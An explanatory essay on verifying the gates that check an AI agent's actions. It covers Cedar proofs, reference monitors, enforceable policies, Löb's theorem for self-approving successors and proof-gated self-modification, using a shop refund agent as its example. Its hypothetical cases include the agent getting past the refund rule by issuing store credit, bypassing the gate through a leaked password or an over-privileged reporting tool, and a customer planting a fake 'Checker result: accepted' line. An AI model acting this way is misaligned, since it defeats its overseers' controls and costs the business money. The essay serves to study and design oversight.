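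They proved on paper that the translation is correct for part of the language. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) covers the full language with proofs checked in Lean. The proofs concern five analyses, which test whether a set of policies allows every request, denies every request, allows only requests that another set allows, is equivalent to another set, or allows no request that another set allows.

Torlak proves that each analysis is sound and complete. Sound means that if the analysis reports that a property holds, the property holds for all well-formed data. Complete means that every counterexample the analysis reports is real. If the solver always returns an answer, this is another form of checker completeness, because when the property holds there is no real counterexample to report, so the analysis has to confirm the property.

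The proofs for the general framework took 505 hours and caught some subtle bugs. After that, writing and proving the five analyses took one working day. The proofs assume that the solver is correct. AWS's production service runs a separate version in Rust, which the proofs don't cover, so its developers compare it with the Lean version in daily random tests. An incomplete analysis can evidently still be useful, since AWS runs an older tool, Zelkova, a billion times a day, and it is sound but not complete.

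In Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*, AWS's Cook and Bice say that Lean-based verification proves the correctness of the policy language that keeps agents "within specified boundaries". The proof covers only the language, so users of the language can still specify the wrong boundaries.

### An action the refund rule doesn't mention

A customer wants to return a $620 order after 45 days, and the gate blocks the refund. The agent then uses another tool to give the customer $620 in store credit. The refund rule doesn't cover store credit, so the agent hasn't broken it, but the shop has still given away $620.

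A gate with *default denial* would have stopped this, because it refuses every action that no rule permits. If the shop forgets to permit something legitimate, a customer will soon complain. If a gate allows everything that no rule forbids, a forgotten prohibition may go unnoticed for years.

Default denial doesn't protect against a permission that is too broad. The shop may want its agent to give $10 of credit for a late delivery, but an employee may write a rule that permits all store credit. Buliani and colleagues report that AWS's gate for agents checks for some mistakes before a policy goes live. It flags policies that would allow or deny everything, and permissions and prohibitions that have no effect. It wouldn't flag a rule that permits credit up to $1,000, because another shop may want that limit.

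Errors can also weaken a prohibition. Cedar refuses a request if any "forbid" policy applies to it, even if another policy permits it. But *How We Built Cedar* (2024) reports that Cedar ignores a policy that causes an error. If an old order has no entry for whether the item was on clearance, looking it up causes an error. Cedar then ignores the shop's ban on clearance refunds, and the ordinary refund rule permits the payment. Cedar's validator can catch this mistake in advance if the shop gives it an accurate description of the order records.

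### Looking for gaps

A solver can search for actions that the rules permit but the shop doesn't want. Suppose the rules permit any amount of store credit k up to 1,000, and somebody then adds the requirement that a + k must not exceed 500 without a manager's approval. If asked for a permitted action that breaks this requirement, the solver might return a = 0, k = 620 and m = false.

Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) announced a tool for such searches in August. The tool uses the solver Z3 to analyse rules written in the Common Expression Language (CEL). The developer writes assumptions and what must follow from them. In Google's example, a policy decides which programs may run on a company's live systems. The developer assumes that nobody has approved the request and that the requester isn't an administrator, and asserts that the policy must refuse the request. The tool finds a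 program with special privileges that the policy admits because one of the policy's conditions doesn't check for approval.

The verifier returns "Verified", "Violated" or "Inconclusive". Google promises that every reported violation is real, because the tool returns "Inconclusive" when a possible problem depends on a function it can't model. The tool also limits how deeply it examines nested data, and a proof from such a bounded search normally holds only up to that limit. In another of Google's examples, an agent tidies up a rule about network ports and drops its brackets, the same mistake as in the refund rule. The verifier finds that the new version opens port 443 outside the live systems.

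All these searches depend on somebody having written the requirement. The solver found the $620 credit only because k was among its variables.

Programmers can also check their tests by deliberately damaging the rule, a method called *mutation testing*. Suppose the shop has four tests for the refund rule: a $100 order after 10 days (accept), a $100 order after 45 days (reject), a $620 order after 10 days without approval (reject), and the same $620 order with approval (accept). Five small alterations give these results:

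| Alteration | Test that notices |
|---|---|
| d ≤ 30 becomes d < 30 | None; it would take an order exactly 30 days old |
| a ≤ 500 becomes a < 500 | None; it would take an order of exactly $500 |
| The time limit disappears | The $100 order after 45 days |
| The exception for a manager's approval disappears | The approved $620 order |
| The brackets move, giving (d ≤ 30 ∧ a ≤ 500) ∨ m | None; it would take a late order with approval |

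The shop needs three more tests. But mutation testing doesn't reveal the missing rule on store credit, because it alters only what somebody has already written.

Altering the program instead can expose a gap in its specification. For example, one could replace zlib's compressor and decompressor with programs that return their input unchanged. The new programs would satisfy the theorem, because decompressing the compressor's output would still give back the original, but they wouldn't compress anything. The theorem doesn't require the compressor's output to be smaller than its input.

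*Hazard analysis* is the most likely of these methods to find the store credit, because it starts from the harm, here the shop giving away something valuable without approval, and works backwards. Somebody lists every tool that could cause this harm, such as refunds, store credit, discount codes, replacement lamps and price corrections. For each tool, they ask what would happen if the agent used it when it shouldn't, failed to use it when it should, used it twice, or entered the wrong amount. The list is limited by what the people making it know.

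### Why no method can certify coverage

Imagine two shops with identical written policies, tools and tests, whose owners have given identical answers to every question so far. One owner would be furious about the store credit and the other wouldn't mind, but nobody has asked either of them about it. Any method that uses only the written material and the answers must give the same result for both shops. If it certifies that the specification covers everything the owner wants to prevent, it is wrong about the first shop. If it refuses, it fails to certify the second shop's specification, which is complete.

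Asking the owners about store credit settles that case, but the same argument applies to any question they haven't been asked, because a solver can compare one written specification with another but not with wishes the owners haven't expressed.

Security engineers have a related problem. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) explains that preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, so to prove that a system meets it, someone must show they have anticipated every possible threat. The paper warns that a narrow focus on protection mechanisms can create false confidence, especially if the mechanisms are logically impossible to defeat.

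### Making sure every action reaches the gate

A perfect rule doesn't help if the agent can act without consulting it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, described a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs. The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three conditions:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
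- The system always invokes it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Saltzer and Schroeder made the condition about invocation one of their design principles and called it *complete mediation*. The course page *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* quotes the principle as "Every access to every object must be checked for authority."

Anderson showed how a real system failed all three conditions. A Honeywell computer's hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, GCOS III, most of which ran with this check switched off. If GCOS III itself counted as the monitor, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. Several teams had also broken into it.

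An agent's tools can create the same problem. Suppose the agent can't write to the order database but can call a reporting tool that has full access to the database and runs any command it receives. The gate approves the call as a harmless report, but the command changes the price of a lamp. By Anderson's reasoning, a program that operates without the check is part of the security mechanism, so the reporting tool has to be as tamper-proof and as easy to analyse as the gate.

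To argue that a gate mediates every refund, the shop's engineers need to do the following:

1. List every way the agent could move money or change an order, including through general tools such as a web browser or a command line.
2. Show that each of these routes leads to the gate. For example, the payment system accepts only the gate's password, and the network blocks any direct connection from the agent.
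3. Show that the agent can't alter the gate, its rules or the approval log.
4. Examine every tool that has its own password as thoroughly as the gate.

AWS's gate applies its policies to every tool call that passes through it. If a developer leaves the payment password in a file and the agent has a command line, the agent can pay without going through the gate.

Testing alone won't establish mediation. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that normal use doesn't reveal unwanted access paths, because legitimate users rarely try them. They recommended a design simple enough for people to inspect line by line. Anderson was also sceptical of hiring experts to break in, because if they fail, the owner learns only that the system's security is unknown.

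A reference monitor also relies on things outside it. Anderson's list includes correct identification of users, physical security, protected communications and working hardware. If the agent can log in as the manager, every refund can pass the monitor with a valid approval.

### Rules that no monitor can enforce

Even a monitor that observes every action can't enforce every rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) studied monitors that observe a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor observes only the current run and has no information about what the program will do next.

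Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only *safety properties*. A rule is a safety property if every violation reaches a point, after finitely many steps, where nothing the program does later can repair it. "No refund above $500 before a manager approves" is a safety property because approval after the payment can't undo the violation. A simple monitor for this rule needs to remember only whether the manager has approved.

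The rule "every customer with a valid claim eventually gets a refund" isn't a safety property. However long a customer has waited, the shop could still pay tomorrow, so the monitor can never detect an irreversible violation. Schneider notes that adding a maximum waiting time, such as 14 days, turns a rule of this type into a safety property.

However, not every safety property is enforceable. On day 14 the monitor can detect that the deadline is about to pass, but stopping the agent won't get the customer paid, and the monitor can't stop time from passing. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues therefore distinguish actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, and use this distinction to work out which rules are enforceable.

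Rules about secrets raise a different difficulty. Suppose the shop keeps a list of suspected fraudsters, and customers mustn't be able to find out whether they are on it. A listed customer asks for a refund, and the agent replies, "Please call us." Whether the reply gives the secret away depends on what the agent tells everyone else:

| Reply to listed customers | Reply to other customers | Does the reply reveal the list? |
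|---|---|---|
| "Please call us" | "Please call us" | No |
| "Please call us" | "Your refund is on its way" | Yes |

The conversation with the listed customer is the same in both rows, so a monitor that watches only that conversation can't distinguish the two cases. It could enforce a stricter rule, such as never letting the agent see the list before it replies, but then the agent couldn't use the list to stop fraud. Schneider's limit doesn't apply to tools that analyse a program before it runs, because they can compare its possible runs.

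### The price of refusing when unsure

A gate that refuses whenever its checker answers "unknown" lets no violation through, provided that the checker is sound, but it also blocks legitimate actions. Suppose the shop's agent requests 1,000 refunds a day, of which 950 obey the policy and 50 don't. The checker can't decide 6% of the legitimate requests and 40% of the others, which tend to be more complicated. That makes 57 legitimate requests and 20 violations, and the shop can treat them in several ways:

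| Treatment of "unknown" | Legitimate refunds blocked | Violations paid | Requests for a person to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| Allow | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Ask a person who is always right | 0 | 0 | 77 |

Of the 77 undecided requests, 57 are legitimate and 20 are not. Refusing them all is still better than allowing them all if a wrongly paid refund costs the shop more than 2.85 times (57 ÷ 20) as much as a wrongly refused one. Reviewing all 77 at three minutes each would take a person nearly four hours a day.

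The losses grow with the number of steps in a task. Suppose a legitimate task needs ten actions, each with a 6% chance of an "unknown", and the agent has no other way to finish if the gate refuses one. If the outcomes are independent, the agent completes the task with probability 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.54, so the gate blocks almost half of such tasks. Reducing the "unknown" rate to 1% raises the probability of completion to 0.90.

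These rates are invented, and real ones depend on the rules and the checker. The shop can lower its rate by giving the solver more time or by writing its rules in a language like Cedar. Neither will help when the shop's records lack a fact needed to apply the rule.

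## Whether an agent can prove its checker sound

A gate that blocks almost half of all ten-step tasks is worth replacing, and the shop's agent could probably write a better one. But someone would have to show that the new gate never accepts a forbidden refund. One apparent solution is to have the agent prove this and the old gate check the proof.

*Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) studies a general version of the problem, which is how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that may be far more intelligent. The agent can't work out exactly what a smarter successor will do, because if it could, it wouldn't need the successor. It has to rely on general facts about how the successor makes decisions.

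### An agent that acts only on proofs

The agent in this research has two parts. The *suggester* is the proposer, a sophisticated program that nobody has to trust. The *verifier* is the checker, and it is simple enough to trust. Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, give the procedure:

1. The suggester receives the agent's observations and a default action. It returns a command, with a proof that the command is no worse than the default.
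2. The verifier checks the proof.
3. If the proof is valid, the agent carries out the command. Otherwise it takes the default action, which for the shop might be to leave the request for a person.

Now suppose the command is to replace the whole agent with a successor that has the same verifier and a better suggester. The proof has to cover everything the successor will ever do. Write T for the formal theory in which the verifier checks proofs, and □φ for "T proves φ". To keep things simple, suppose that the verifier wants a proof that an action is safe, and that the default is always safe. The argument for the successor is then:

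- The successor takes an action other than the default only if its verifier has accepted a proof that the action is safe.
- If the verifier accepts such a proof, then T proves that the action is safe.
- If T proves that the action is safe, then it is safe.

The first two statements are facts about a program, and T can prove them if the program is correct. The last is a case of the *reflection principle* (□φ → φ), the statement, inside a formal theory, that whatever the theory proves is true. It looks harmless because the old agent already acts on proofs in T.

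### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb published the theorem that blocks this argument in 1955, in answer to a question by the logician Leon Henkin. For any theory T that contains basic arithmetic, if T proves □S → S, then T proves S. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, lists what the derivation needs:

- *Self-reference*: there is a sentence L for which T proves L ⇔ (□L → S). L amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then S".
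- *Necessitation*: if T proves φ, then T also proves □φ.
- *Distribution*: T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- *Introspection*: T proves □φ → □□φ.

Let S be "it is safe to send the shop's entire balance to a stranger", and assume that T proves □S → S. Then T proves each of these lines:

1. L → (□L → S), which is half of the equivalence for L.
2. □(L → (□L → S)), by necessitation.
3. □L → □(□L → S), by distribution.
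4. □L → (□□L → □S), by distribution again.
5. □L → □□L, by introspection.
6. □L → □S, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □L → S, from line 6 and the assumption □S → S.
8. L, because line 7 is the other side of the equivalence for L.
9. □L, by necessitation.
10. S, from lines 7 and 9.

This holds whatever S is about. If T proves "whatever T proves safe is safe" for every action, then T proves every action safe. A valid certificate therefore exists for sending the money to the stranger, and the verifier would be right to accept it under its own rules.

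### Checking one certificate at a time

This problem does not arise when the verifier checks an individual proof. When it receives a proof that a refund is safe, it checks each line, and if the proof is valid, the agent pays the refund. T does not have to prove anything about itself, because the engineers who built the agent decided that a valid proof in T is a good enough reason to act and wrote that rule into the code.

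If the agent also wants to use "this refund is safe" as a premise, it can copy the proof, because it reasons in T too. Löb's theorem allows this. When T proves S, it also proves □S → S, which follows directly from S. The agent can therefore prove the reflection principle for every statement it has proved, but not for statements whose proofs it hasn't seen.

*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that builds an assistant to reason in exactly the same theory as itself. When the assistant reports that it has proved A, the machine can't conclude A from the report. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it can predict the result. Sometimes even that is impossible, because a short argument can show that a proof exists even when the proof is astronomically long.

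The shop's engineers can let the agent replace its suggester at any time, without a proof, because the old verifier must still check a separate certificate for each action.

A new verifier is harder, but the agent can still prove that the new program accepts only what T proves. This claim is about whether a program follows the rules of T, and Löb's theorem doesn't forbid proving it. If the engineers adopt it as their standard for new verifiers, the agent can meet the standard without the reflection principle. But the agent can then never move to a verifier with stronger axioms, since that verifier would accept things that T doesn't prove.

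### What a stronger theory can vouch for

A theory T is consistent if it doesn't prove 0 = 1. Inside T, this is the statement ¬□(0 = 1), which is equivalent to □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, if T proves this implication, it also proves 0 = 1. So a consistent theory that contains basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which he published in 1931.

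A stronger theory can prove a weaker one consistent. For example, set theory proves that the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent by constructing the set of whole numbers and showing that every axiom is true of them. The soundness proof for con-leche works the same way, so it has to assume a set theory without proof.

Such a proof won't reassure anyone who seriously doubts the weaker theory. If the axioms of arithmetic were inconsistent, set theory would be too, and it would still prove arithmetic consistent, since an inconsistent theory proves everything. The proof is more useful for finding mistakes in a particular program or set of rules, when nobody much doubts the set theory.

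An agent could use the difference in strength to approve its successors. Kumar and Fallenstein call this *descending trust*. The first agent reasons in a theory T₁₀₀, which proves that whatever T₉₉ proves is true. It can therefore approve a successor that reasons in T₉₉, that successor can approve one that reasons in T₉₈, and so on.

If the shop's agent replaced itself every night, the chain would run out after 100 nights. Each successor would also be able to prove less than the one before, even though it was meant to be an improvement. Starting with a stronger theory only delays the end of the chain. Even an agent whose theory proves every Tₙ sound has to choose a particular n for its first successor, perhaps a billion, and n then falls by one with each replacement.

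### Successors as strong as their parents

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff looked for a better approach in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent *tiles* if it can approve a successor built like itself, which can approve another, and so on, without each successor needing a weaker theory than the agent before it.

Löb's theorem still applies if the chain of theories never ends. Suppose T₀ has axioms stating that whatever T₁ proves is true, T₁ has the same axioms about T₂, and so on. No theory has such axioms about itself, but the theories are identical except for their numbering. Adding one to every index in a T₀ proof therefore gives a T₁ proof, and T₀ can prove that this always works. So T₀ can prove that if T₀ proves φ, then T₁ proves φ, and therefore φ is true. This is the reflection principle for T₀ itself, so by Löb's theorem T₀ is inconsistent.

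Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repaired this by having Tₙ vouch for Tₙ₊₁ only if the number n doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a standard set theory. A computer can check this for any particular n, so each agent can approve the next. But T₀ can't prove that the condition holds for every n, so the trick with the indices no longer works.

The repaired theories are consistent if ZF is, but T₀ now proves that some number encodes a contradiction in ZF. If no number did, the trick would work again and T₀ would be inconsistent, so T₀ can rule that possibility out. The agent could trust its descendants, but it would also be convinced that standard set theory is inconsistent.

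Their other construction adds to the theory a symbol κ, which stands for some whole number that the axioms don't specify. Under a new axiom, if κ is greater than 0, then whatever the theory proves about κ is true of κ − 1. Suppose a successor proves that its plan will cause no bad refunds for κ days. Its parent can conclude that the plan will cause none for κ − 1 days, provided that κ isn't 0.

The argument that this is consistent is short:

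1. If κ = 0, the new axiom makes no claim, so it is true.
2. Suppose all the axioms are true when κ is some number n. Then everything the theory proves is true when κ = n.
3. Now let κ = n + 1. The new axiom claims that whatever the theory proves holds for n, and the previous step has just established that.

So the axioms are true for every value of κ, including a million. Humans studying the theory from outside can pick a value as large as they like, but the agent can't prove that κ is even as large as 1, so all its conclusions about successors hold only if κ is large enough. It is also unclear what κ would mean to an agent with real goals in the world. Kumar and Fallenstein use a related construction called *model polymorphism*, and say that improvements to it "would be nice".

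### Acting on what is provable, or assertible

Engineers could let the agent act without concluding that the action is safe, as long as it proves A, the statement that licenses the action, or proves that T proves A. Weaver finds that this fix handles the assistant's report and the astronomically long proof, but fails in other cases. The agent may prove that, for each number n, T proves A(n), when the licence requires "for every n, A(n)". Or it may prove "A is true or T proves A" without being able to tell which.

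Weaver's own solution is a second notion, *assertibility*. A statement is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it, which need not be a formal proof in any particular theory. Weaver adds this notion to T, with axioms that include the following:

- If A, then A is assertible.
- If A(n) is assertible for each n, then "for every n, A(n)" is assertible.

The enlarged theory proves that all its own theorems are assertible, which settles the difficult cases. If the agent proves "A is true or the theory proves A", then A is assertible either way. If the agent proves that, for every n, the theory proves A(n), then each A(n) is assertible, and so is "for every n, A(n)".

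| What the agent has proved | Can it act if "T proves A" is a licence? | Can it act if "A is assertible" is a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| T proves A | Yes | Yes |
| A is true or T proves A | No | Yes |
| T proves A(n) for each n, when it needs "for every n, A(n)" | No | Yes |

Weaver also proves that if T is sound, the enlarged theory never proves a false statement of arithmetic, and never proves that such a statement is assertible.

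The theory has no general rule for inferring A from "A is assertible". The sentence "this sentence is not assertible" shows why. If it were true, it would be assertible by the first axiom above, and also not assertible, so it is false. If everything assertible were true, this false sentence would not be assertible. But then it would also be true, which is a contradiction. To avoid further contradictions, the theory must also drop the assumption that every statement is either true or false, at least for statements about assertibility.

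An agent that uses Weaver's theory can show that its successor's actions are assertibly safe, but it has no general principle for concluding from this that they are safe. The engineers have to supply that step when they write the licence, much as they did when they let the verifier act on proofs in T.

### Dropping one of the conditions

Since Löb's derivation uses four conditions, a logic that lacks one of them might avoid its conclusion. Ahrenbach explores this with logics of knowledge and belief, where □φ means "the agent knows φ" or "the agent believes φ". The standard logics include introspection, which means that an agent that believes something also believes that it believes it. Ahrenbach shows that introspection and self-reference together make several of these logics contradictory, so he drops introspection. His agents may believe something only if, as far as they can tell, they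 might know it, and they can know something without knowing that they know it.

This may be a better description of people, but an agent that relies on a proof checker can't make much use of it. If T proves φ, a program can check the finite proof, and T is strong enough to describe that check. Introspection therefore holds for proofs in T.

Dropping introspection also leaves an older contradiction in place, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague described in 1960. Ahrenbach's logics keep the rules that whatever an agent knows is true and that the agent knows every theorem. Take the sentence "the agent doesn't know this sentence". If the agent knew it, it would be true, so the agent wouldn't know it. The agent therefore doesn't know it, which makes it true. But this argument proves the sentence, so by the second rule the agent does know it, which is a contradiction. Ahrenbach wants his agents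 to be able to reason about self-referential sentences, but they still can't do so consistently when the sentences are about knowledge.

### Probabilities in place of proofs

*Logical induction*, an algorithm that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, replaces certainty with probabilities. It assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, including statements nobody has proved, and revises them each day as a program proves more theorems.

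The probabilities work like market prices. If the algorithm gives φ a probability of 70%, a share that pays $1 if φ turns out to be true costs 70 cents. The algorithm sets its prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money. If the prices stayed predictably wrong forever, such a trader could exploit the error to make unlimited profits.

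The algorithm can also assign probabilities to its own future probabilities, and over time it comes to trust them. Write P for its probabilities today and P′ for those at some later date. Roughly, for any statement φ and number p,

P(φ, given that P′(φ) > p) is at least about p.

So if the algorithm supposes that it will later be more than 90% sure of φ, then under that supposition it is at least about 90% sure of φ now. This resembles the reflection principle but doesn't lead to Löb's conclusion, because it concerns degrees of belief and holds only approximately.

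The guarantee applies only in the long run, so the relation can fail on any finite number of days, and nobody knows in advance when the algorithm will become reliable about a given kind of question. The algorithm is also far too slow to use in practice. Even if it were fast, a shop whose agent got 10% of its refunds wrong might still prefer a proof. Kumar and Fallenstein say that a successor to the suggester-verifier design should, among other things, support logical induction.

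### Trying to build one

Kumar and Fallenstein wanted to find out whether the theory works when implemented on a computer. They used *higher-order logic*, which can make statements about all properties as well as all objects, and HOL, a proof assistant for it.

Their test environment is Botworld, a grid on which robots can inspect, build, destroy and reprogram other robots. They aimed to build a robot that can replace itself with a provably safe robot of the same suggester-verifier design. "Safe" might mean, for example, that a certain robot on the grid survives.

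By 2017 they had formalised Botworld, designed the suggester-verifier program and proved part of its correctness. The library for model polymorphism and Candle, the theorem prover they planned to build on, were both unfinished.

Much of the difficulty came from scale. To prove something about its successor, a robot needs a complete copy of Botworld inside the logic, along with the definition of its goal and the machinery for model polymorphism. A library that Fallenstein and Kumar presented in 2015 could translate definitions into such a copy, but doubling the number of definitions more than doubled the time it took. They were working on an alternative that assumed as many of the definitions as possible.

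They concluded that a self-improving Botworld robot "looks possible, but with more effort than anticipated". They estimated that the remaining work would take four person-years, on top of the more than 25 already spent on the tools they relied on. They also thought it was too early to prove that AI systems in general are safe, because nobody could yet write the specification.

### Proofs for every change

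*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026), an invited paper at the logic conference LICS, describes a working system that changes itself only with proofs. It has a *substrate* (the system that changes), a *proposer* (which may be a language model), and a *gate*, which admits a change only if it comes with the evidence that the gate's policy requires.

In Amin's example the substrate is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. It normally can't evaluate the expression (2 3 4), because 2 isn't a function. A proposer suggests that applying a number should mean multiplication, so that (2 3 4) gives 24. The policy requires a *conservative extension*, which means that whatever worked before must still give the same result. For example, (+ 1 2) must still give 3. Lean's kernel checks a proof that the change meets this requirement, and the gate admits it. The gate rejects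 another proposal, which would double every numerical result, because (+ 1 2) would then give 6 and so there is no valid proof.

Löb's theorem is not an obstacle here, because each change needs its own certificate. Conservative extensions also compose. If the first change doesn't alter the old results, and the second doesn't alter the results that hold after the first, then the two together don't alter the old results.

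Amin also allows changes to the policy, but only through another gate one level up, which has its own policy, and so on. The shop could correct its refund rule this way. Counting earlier refunds towards the $500 limit isn't a conservative extension, because it rejects refunds that the old rule accepted, so the lowest gate would refuse the repair. Somebody would first have to change the policy one level up. The kernel remains a trusted program at every level, and the reasons for trusting it come from outside the tower. Amin leaves open the theory of repeated reflection and the question of which systems no gate can govern.

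### Replacing the evaluator by test results

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine* is a theoretical design for a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. According to the discussion *AI reflection problem*, in simple environments it never improves its proof verifier. For example, if pulling a lever gives the maximum reward, the machine proves that pulling it for ever is the best strategy and switches to that. In harder environments, it isn't clear that the machine would ever finish searching for a proof, so Löb's theorem may be only one of its problems.

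Recent systems named after the Gödel machine use tests instead of proofs. An agent edits its own code, and the system favours versions that do well on a benchmark. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, go further and let the evaluator change too, which is useful for tasks such as writing papers, where the only available evaluator is another model. The search runs in stages:

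1. During a stage, one fixed evaluator scores all the agents.
2. Meanwhile the system develops rival evaluators and tests them on a separate set of examples with known answers, such as papers that humans accepted or rejected.
3. At the end of the stage, a rival takes over only if it has the highest cautious score on these examples. The cautious score is a low estimate of the evaluator's accuracy, so a rival that got 9 out of 10 right would not displace an evaluator that got 80 out of 100.
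4. The system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator.

If each measured accuracy is within η of the true one, a new evaluator's true accuracy on the examples is at most 2η below that of the evaluator it replaces. For example, if measurements are off by at most two percentage points, accuracy can fall by at most four points. This bound applies only to accuracy on those examples and is not a soundness theorem.

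The method helped with programming, where real tests exist as well. On held-out tasks from a benchmark called DeepSWE, the best agent passed 82.1%, compared with 75.0% for a search with a fixed evaluator. A panel of four model reviewers accepted 40.5% of the best writer's papers, compared with 21.8% of those from the fixed-evaluator search. An acceptance by such a judge may mean little, because one reviewer accepted 1% of the papers from the fixed-evaluator search and another accepted 64%. On mathematical proofs, the best system had a higher average mark than a hand-built one but earned full marks less often, 48.3% of the time compared with 55.0%.

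This procedure doesn't need the reflection principle, because nobody claims to have proved the new evaluator right. It relies instead on a fixed set of human judgments that the system can't edit. In a post about the work, Iacob and colleagues point out that these fixed examples stop the evaluator from drifting but also limit it to what the examples can measure. They try to get past this limit by rewarding a new reviewer for rejecting machine-written papers that the old one had accepted. This corrected the old reviewer's bias towards machine-written papers, which it had favoured by a factor of up to 1.91.

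### Do real agents run into this?

A language model doesn't reason in one fixed theory. It mixes mathematics, habit and guesswork, contradicts itself, and can believe that Lean is sound without a proof, as most mathematicians do. Critics have therefore objected that the obstacle arises only for a very particular kind of agent. They add that people who verify software rarely encounter it. Someone who replaces a slow sorting routine with a faster one proves that both return the same list, and doesn't need to prove that the logic is sound. An agent can also choose successors that are easy to reason about.

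This objection works well for individual changes, but less well when the agent can't examine what it is approving. If each successor writes its own successor, the first agent knows nothing about the design of the thousandth. It would have to argue that the thousandth is safe because each generation acts only on valid proofs, and Löb's theorem blocks this kind of argument. A shop's refund agent doesn't need a thousand generations of successors, so the difficulty is mostly theoretical for now.

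A model can believe informally that Lean is sound, but that belief doesn't help if the gate requires a Lean proof that everything Lean proves is true. Löb's theorem implies that no such proof exists unless Lean is inconsistent. The gate could accept the model's opinion instead, but then a learned judge, with its own error rate, would decide whether to replace the one component that was supposed to be more reliable than a learned judge.

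## Steps that cannot be delegated

The mathematician James Maynard noted in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026) that no human yet fully understands the computer-checked proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. An agent that can't follow such a proof can have a proof checker verify it.

Other steps are harder to delegate. Suppose the shop's agent has a correct verdict that order 81 qualifies for a refund, but the customer was writing about order 18. A program could easily compare the two order numbers, but only if someone had thought to ask for that check.

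### Accepting a proof that nobody has read

In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the problem to 1,834 cases and used a computer to check them. No one has yet found a proof that people can check without a computer.

Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem had introduced a new kind of evidence into mathematics. Knowledge is *a priori* if its justification comes from reasoning alone, and *a posteriori*, or empirical, if the justification also depends on experience. On Tymoczko's view, anyone who accepts the theorem relies on the premise that carefully written programs give true results. The evidence for that premise is experience with machines, so knowledge of the theorem is partly empirical.

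Kai-Yee Wong reports that Detlefsen and Luker contended that Tymoczko's reasoning would make typical mathematical proofs empirical, not only those that use computers. Someone who does a long calculation on paper also relies on pen, eyesight and memory. Swart (1980) argued instead that all mathematical truths are a priori, no matter how people arrive at them.

Tyler Burge's 1998 reply starts from memory. A mathematician halfway through a proof remembers that she proved a lemma yesterday. She uses the lemma without first reasoning that it is probably true because her memory is usually reliable, and yesterday's reasoning still supports it. On Burge's account, as Malmgren (2006) summarises it, memory and other people's testimony can pass on whatever kind of warrant (whatever makes a belief reasonable to hold) the source had, if all goes well. Burge extended this account to computers and concluded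 that Appel and Haken could know their theorem a priori because the computer had done their reasoning for them.

Burge calls this right to rely on a source an *entitlement*. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his *Cognition through Understanding*, an entitlement, unlike a justification, does not require people to be able to cite reasons. It lapses when there is good reason to doubt the source. In the continuing dispute, *Computers as a source of a posteriori knowledge in mathematics* argues that Mark McEvoy's later defence of a priori computer proofs fails.

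When an agent sends a proof to Lean and reads only the word "accepted", Tymoczko's view implies that it also needs the premise that Lean accepts only true statements, and that its confidence in the theorem depends on its confidence in that premise. On Burge's view, the agent can use the theorem without the premise unless it has reason for doubt. Burge's argument suits Lean's kernel, which applies known rules one step at a time, as a patient person would, but it doesn't suit a learned judge, because nobody can say what reasoning the judge has carried out for the agent.

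In practice the two views differ less than this suggests. Both imply that if Lean's developers announce a flaw in the kernel, the agent should reconsider what it accepted, so it needs a record of which checker and version it used for each conclusion. Tymoczko's premise would appear in such a record. An agent built on Burge's view should keep one too, even if the theorem's justification doesn't rest on that record.

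A language model may mistake text in a message for a real verdict from the checker. For example, a customer can write "Checker result: accepted" in an email. An agent that reads messages from strangers always has some reason to doubt such a line, so ordinary code should confirm that a verdict came from the checker.

### From "accepted" to acting

Suppose the verdict is genuine. The agent knows that the checker accepted p, where p is "this refund is allowed", but to pay the refund it has to rely on p itself. Lewis Carroll, the author of *Alice in Wonderland*, described the difficulty in 1895. In the dialogue by Carroll, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise accepts two statements about a triangle:

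- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise accepts premises A and B but not the conclusion Z, that the two sides of a triangle are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to grant C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C but still not Z, so Achilles adds D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Then he needs E, and so on. Months later, they have written down 1,001 steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

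An agent that wants a check for everything can get stuck in the same way:

1. The checker accepts p.
2. The agent isn't sure that this is a good enough reason to rely on p. It asks the checker about the statement "if the checker accepts p, then p is true".
3. The checker accepts that statement too.
4. The agent now has another verdict, and has to decide whether that verdict is a good enough reason to rely on the statement.

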